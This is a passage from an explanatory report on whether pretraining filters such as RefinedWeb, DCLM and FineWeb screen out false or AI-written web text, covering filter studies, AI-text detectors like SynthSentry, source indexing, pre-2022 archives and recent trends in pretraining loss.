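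Readers can also suspect the wrong source. Retraction Watch illustrated its article on "vegetative electron microscopy" with a scan of the 1959 page. Several readers mistook the scan for the suspect paper and accused the site of missing the gap between the columns. One asked who was writing its articles. Other readers replied that the gap was the point of the article.

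## Whether filters keep false text out of training data

Editors and reference checkers miss many errors, so faulty text goes online, where crawlers collect it. Before training a model, developers discard most of what crawlers collect, using filters designed to remove junk such as spam, menus and garbled pages. None of the main public filters checks whether a statement is true.

### What the filters test

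Mohri and colleagues applied five public filters to the same random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. Three of the filters are single rules and two are combinations.

| Filter | What it tests | Share of the text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Whether a small classifier rates the page as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Whether too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat | 45.3% |
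| Stop words | Whether common words such as "the", "of" and "with" occur at least twice | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | The three rules above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

These filters would treat the made-up survey on cache folding much the same whether or not someone corrected its 43% claim.

The quality classifier is the only step that comes close to judging content. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers moved from fixed rules to classifiers. For early corpora such as C4, they dropped lines that did not end in punctuation. Later, they asked a language model to rate pages, for instance on whether they were educational. Rating billions of pages this way costs too much, so developers have the large model rate a sample and train a small model to predict its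 ratings for the rest. FineWeb-Edu's developers used such a classifier to select educational pages from FineWeb.

The classifier in DCLM learned from examples of good text instead. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that these examples came from OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. OpenHermes consists mostly of questions and answers written by AI models, and ELI5 of explanations for beginners from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The classifier scores pages by their words and short word sequences, so it favours pages worded like clear explanations. AI-written tutorials are usually worded this way, whether or not they are correct.

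Filtering improves models' scores on the tests that developers use. Gowtham and colleagues tested their own company's filters by training models with 530 million parameters on text from successive stages of filtering. The average test score rose from 41.23 with plain extracted text to 48.22 after the last stage. One of their two classifiers selects pages that resemble the test questions. But developers who choose filters by test scores will not notice that a filter lets through false claims about a new technique unless a test covers it.

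### Training on everything

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues reported that filters may eventually become unnecessary. They trained models on the unfiltered sample and on each of the five filtered versions, repeating the text many times when that helped. Across the study, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They measured the models' loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-generated texts called Cosmopedia.

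The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and probably always would. The unfiltered text was the worst choice when computing power was scarce, but it gave models with at least 330 million parameters the lowest loss once training was long enough. Because DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, far too few for a large model, the team repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results.

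The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample, random strings of letters and additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both made small models worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. For the 330-million-parameter model, adding shuffled pages eventually lowered the loss in every mixture except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and the model trained on that mixture was still improving when the team stopped training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn something from it.

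The team repeated the test with samples of up to 10 billion tokens to see whether the result would hold for a full-sized corpus, but compared unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters began to do better with unfiltered text after about one pass over the smallest sample, about three over a 2-billion-token sample and about ten over the largest. Bigger models needed fewer passes. The researchers extended these trends to all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM crawl and predict that unfiltered text would give better results than RefinedWeb once training reaches around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

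That is about 2,000 times what Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest training runs at the time, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The figure is a long extrapolation, since the full crawl is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. Until computing power is that abundant, they expect filtering to remain important.

Their results are weaker evidence about false text. The crawl ended before 2023, so it contained little AI-written text, and the paper does not settle whether more of it would do harm. The junk was also easy to recognise. The researchers suggest that a large model can process junk separately from good text, so that one does not interfere with the other. In their simplified mathematical illustration of this, the two kinds of input never overlap.

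In one of their tests, the model trained with added shuffled pages lost its advantage over the model trained without them only at the first token of a page, where nothing yet indicates whether the rest is in normal order. A fluent survey with a wrong figure may contain no sign of the error anywhere on the page.

Mohri and colleagues accept this limit. They expect that a model trained on enough pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France would learn the wrong capital. They argue that such pages are rare. Their evidence is a brief search of the crawl for facts from four subjects in a general-knowledge test, in which GPT-5-mini judged whether each page it was given supported or contradicted the correct answer.

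| Subject | Average number of supporting pages | Average number of contradicting pages |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

This is reassuring about textbook facts, which many people had explained correctly before language models became common. It is little reassurance about a technique from last year, because AI-written summaries of it may outnumber the pages by people who have read the original paper.

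### What gets past the filters

In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested filters on pages of machine-made nonsense from one website. Neighbouring words on these pages fit together, but the sentences mean nothing. Common Crawl had stored 36 of the pages in two of its 2025 crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from those crawls and found one of the 36. It included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

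When the team ran archived pages from the site through a copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed, which fits with finding one page out of 36. Of random crawled pages, 8.7% passed. Only 28.1% of those random pages were in English, and FineWeb keeps only English, so the rate for ordinary English pages must have been roughly 31%. The nonsense was therefore about a tenth as likely to pass as an ordinary English page. The search covered only one source of nonsense, so it can't show how much FineWeb contains in total.

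The filters did worse with text that read normally but contained deliberate errors. Three people checked 158 of these texts and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or faulty reasoning, in 69.6% of them.

| Text | Passed FineWeb | Passed C4 | Passed DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text with errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Random crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

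DCLM-Baseline removed nearly all the faulty text, but also nearly all the real documentation. Most rejected texts failed because they were formatted like technical documentation, and no filter rejected a text for being wrong. FineWeb kept a far smaller share of the real documentation than of the faulty text, so a filter like this can keep a false tutorial and discard the manual that would correct it.

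Zhang and colleagues also applied DCLM's quality classifier without the earlier steps. It rated 42.6% of the faulty texts as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the faulty texts a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14). The faulty texts probably scored higher than an average AI-written blog post would, because most of them imitated technical documentation. The result still shows that a high quality score is poor evidence of accuracy.

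Mohri and colleagues derive a condition for when a filter helps a model learn a fact. They assume that the model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training pages, with more weight for pages closer to the question. If all pages have equal weight, then

share of correct pages after filtering = c / (c + (1 − c) × r)

where c is the share of correct pages before filtering, and r is the share of wrong pages that the filter keeps divided by the share of correct pages that it keeps. The filter helps only if r is below 1.

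Suppose ten pages give the right figure for a technique and 30 give the same wrong one, so c is 25%. A filter that keeps a fifth of the right pages and a fifth of the wrong ones leaves c at 25%, even though it removes 80% of the wrong pages. If it kept wrong pages 3.8 times as often as right ones, the ratio of 42.6% to 11.2%, c would fall to 8%. Nobody has measured r for AI-written surveys, so filtering them could help, harm or make no difference.

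Quality scores seem to depend little on whether text is AI-written. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran an AI-text detector on the FineWeb-Edu corpus. The estimated probability of AI authorship was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, while the average educational score stayed nearly constant. That average covers only pages that had already passed the filter, which limits how far it could move, but the rise in estimated AI authorship shows that the filter let AI-written text through.

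### Screening for AI-written text

If filters cannot recognise false claims, developers could try to remove AI-written pages instead. In a corpus that is 24% AI-written, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% would reduce that share to about 6%, while discarding 3% of the human-written text. But it would also discard accurate AI-written pages and leave people's mistakes in place. The AI-written text that remained would probably come disproportionately from the newest models, whose output detectors often miss.

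*SynthSentry*, from September 2026, describes a tool that scores whole batches of text instead of single pages, so that errors on individual pages partly cancel out. It takes three measurements:

1. How varied the vocabulary is.
2. How quickly word sequences become rare as one goes down a list from the most common to the least.
3. How much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Earlier research suggests that they disagree less about AI-written text.

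The tool then calculates how far the batch is from text written before language models were common:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three measurements for the batch, and μ is the list of their averages in the older text. Σ describes how much each measurement normally varies and how far they vary together, so the tool doesn't count the same oddity twice. If the measurements were unrelated and differed from μ by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3.

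The score ranked 36 small batches with known shares of synthetic text almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. The researchers had written the synthetic text themselves in repetitive sentences, which made it easy to identify by its vocabulary. They also tested text from four small language models. In a random pair of one human-written and one generated document, the tool rated the generated one as more suspicious between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. This test used only 12 documents of each kind, and none of the generators was close to a current model.

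The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean text, but their first threshold flagged 21% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold on a separate collection of clean text lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%. Most of the clean samples came from templates, so the rate might differ for real legal or medical documents.

The team also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model. They mixed eight made-up facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on it. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts before they removed anything, which left little room for improvement. The researchers attribute this to the test's design, since the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it. When they removed the most suspicious three quarters of the collection, recall fell to five or six facts because some of the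 removed pages contained them. The test does show that setting the threshold too low risks removing rare facts.

Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, the full test would take roughly 155 to 294 days per billion tokens, and pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens. Graphics processors would be much faster, but the team had none to test with. Using the three language models only for borderline batches cut the time by about 62%.

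### Source records, weights and old archives

A developer who records where each page came from can at least remove an error after someone finds it. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. The index stores each page's web address with its text, and no search took more than two seconds. With such an index, a developer could find every page that mentions "vegetative electron microscopy" and delete only those that repeat the mistake.

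A web address identifies the site that published a page but not who wrote it or where its figures came from. In the 43% example, the address of the second blog would not lead anyone to the survey containing the original mistake. Also, an index helps only with errors somebody has already found.

Developers could also use the addresses to weight sources, for instance by repeating pages from universities and journals during training and using fewer from unknown sites. This would reduce the amount of AI-written text, since Visokay and colleagues found far less of it at .edu and .gov addresses than at .com addresses. Developers would have to apply the weights themselves, because the document experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that models do not reliably trust a claim more when the text names a respected source. But there is little published evidence on whether weighting reduces false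 beliefs. It could easily make a model worse at new techniques, which engineers often explain first on company blogs. The journals given more weight also print nonexistent references and miscitations.

The most reliable way to avoid AI-written text is to use pages that crawlers saved before 2022. There is a lot of this material. Strict filtering of the DCLM crawl, which ended before 2023, leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens, a quarter of what Meta used for a recent Llama model. RefinedWeb's looser rules would leave around 31 trillion if they kept the same share of the full crawl as they did of the sample, though many would be duplicates.

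The drawback is that older text goes out of date. Thomas and colleagues took three web corpora and trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on the text from each year. Each model predicted text from nearby years best and did worse as the gap grew. Performance fell more when a model trained on older text had to predict newer text than the other way round. Language and subjects change, and they found that this drift began long before ChatGPT, so AI-written text cannot explain all of it.

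For technical knowledge, the gap is more serious than a slightly higher loss, because an archive from 2021 contains nothing about a technique from 2025. Developers can use old text for established facts, and tools such as SynthSentry need it for comparison. But text about new work has to come from recent pages, where the share of AI-written text is highest.

### Whether current models show any harm

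The best public evidence suggests that AI-written text is not making models worse in general. If it were, new models should be getting worse at predicting real text, or at least improving more slowly. The evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which the company's chief scientist published in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) calls for developers to use pretraining loss to compare models and agree on safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured after pretraining and before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

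In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

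This is strong evidence against a general collapse at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that AI-written text is harmless, because other improvements could have outweighed any damage. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden improvement has little to do with the quality of web text. OpenAI may also filter its data well, keep old text or rewrite pages on purpose. Any of these would limit the harm from AI-written text, so the improvement doesn't show that the raw text is harmless.

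OpenAI also measured the loss on its own program code, which is weak evidence of whether a model has learned false facts from the web. A model could predict this code better every month while learning a wrong benchmark score from 50 blog posts. Even on ordinary text, such errors would be hard to see in the loss. In the earlier example, a model that had learned wrong values for one token in 10,000 had a loss only 0.00045 higher. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, its models' loss has fallen by that much every day since February 2026.

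Public corpora have improved too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. The growth of AI-written text therefore did not cancel out the benefits of better crawling and filtering. However, they tested the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, so they would probably not have noticed a loss of specialist knowledge.

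The few direct checks of whether models learn errors from their training data have had mixed results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the models that Topaz's team tested rarely repeated nonexistent references that were already in print. Repetition may explain the difference, since the phrase had spread to many pages, while most fake references appear only once or twice.
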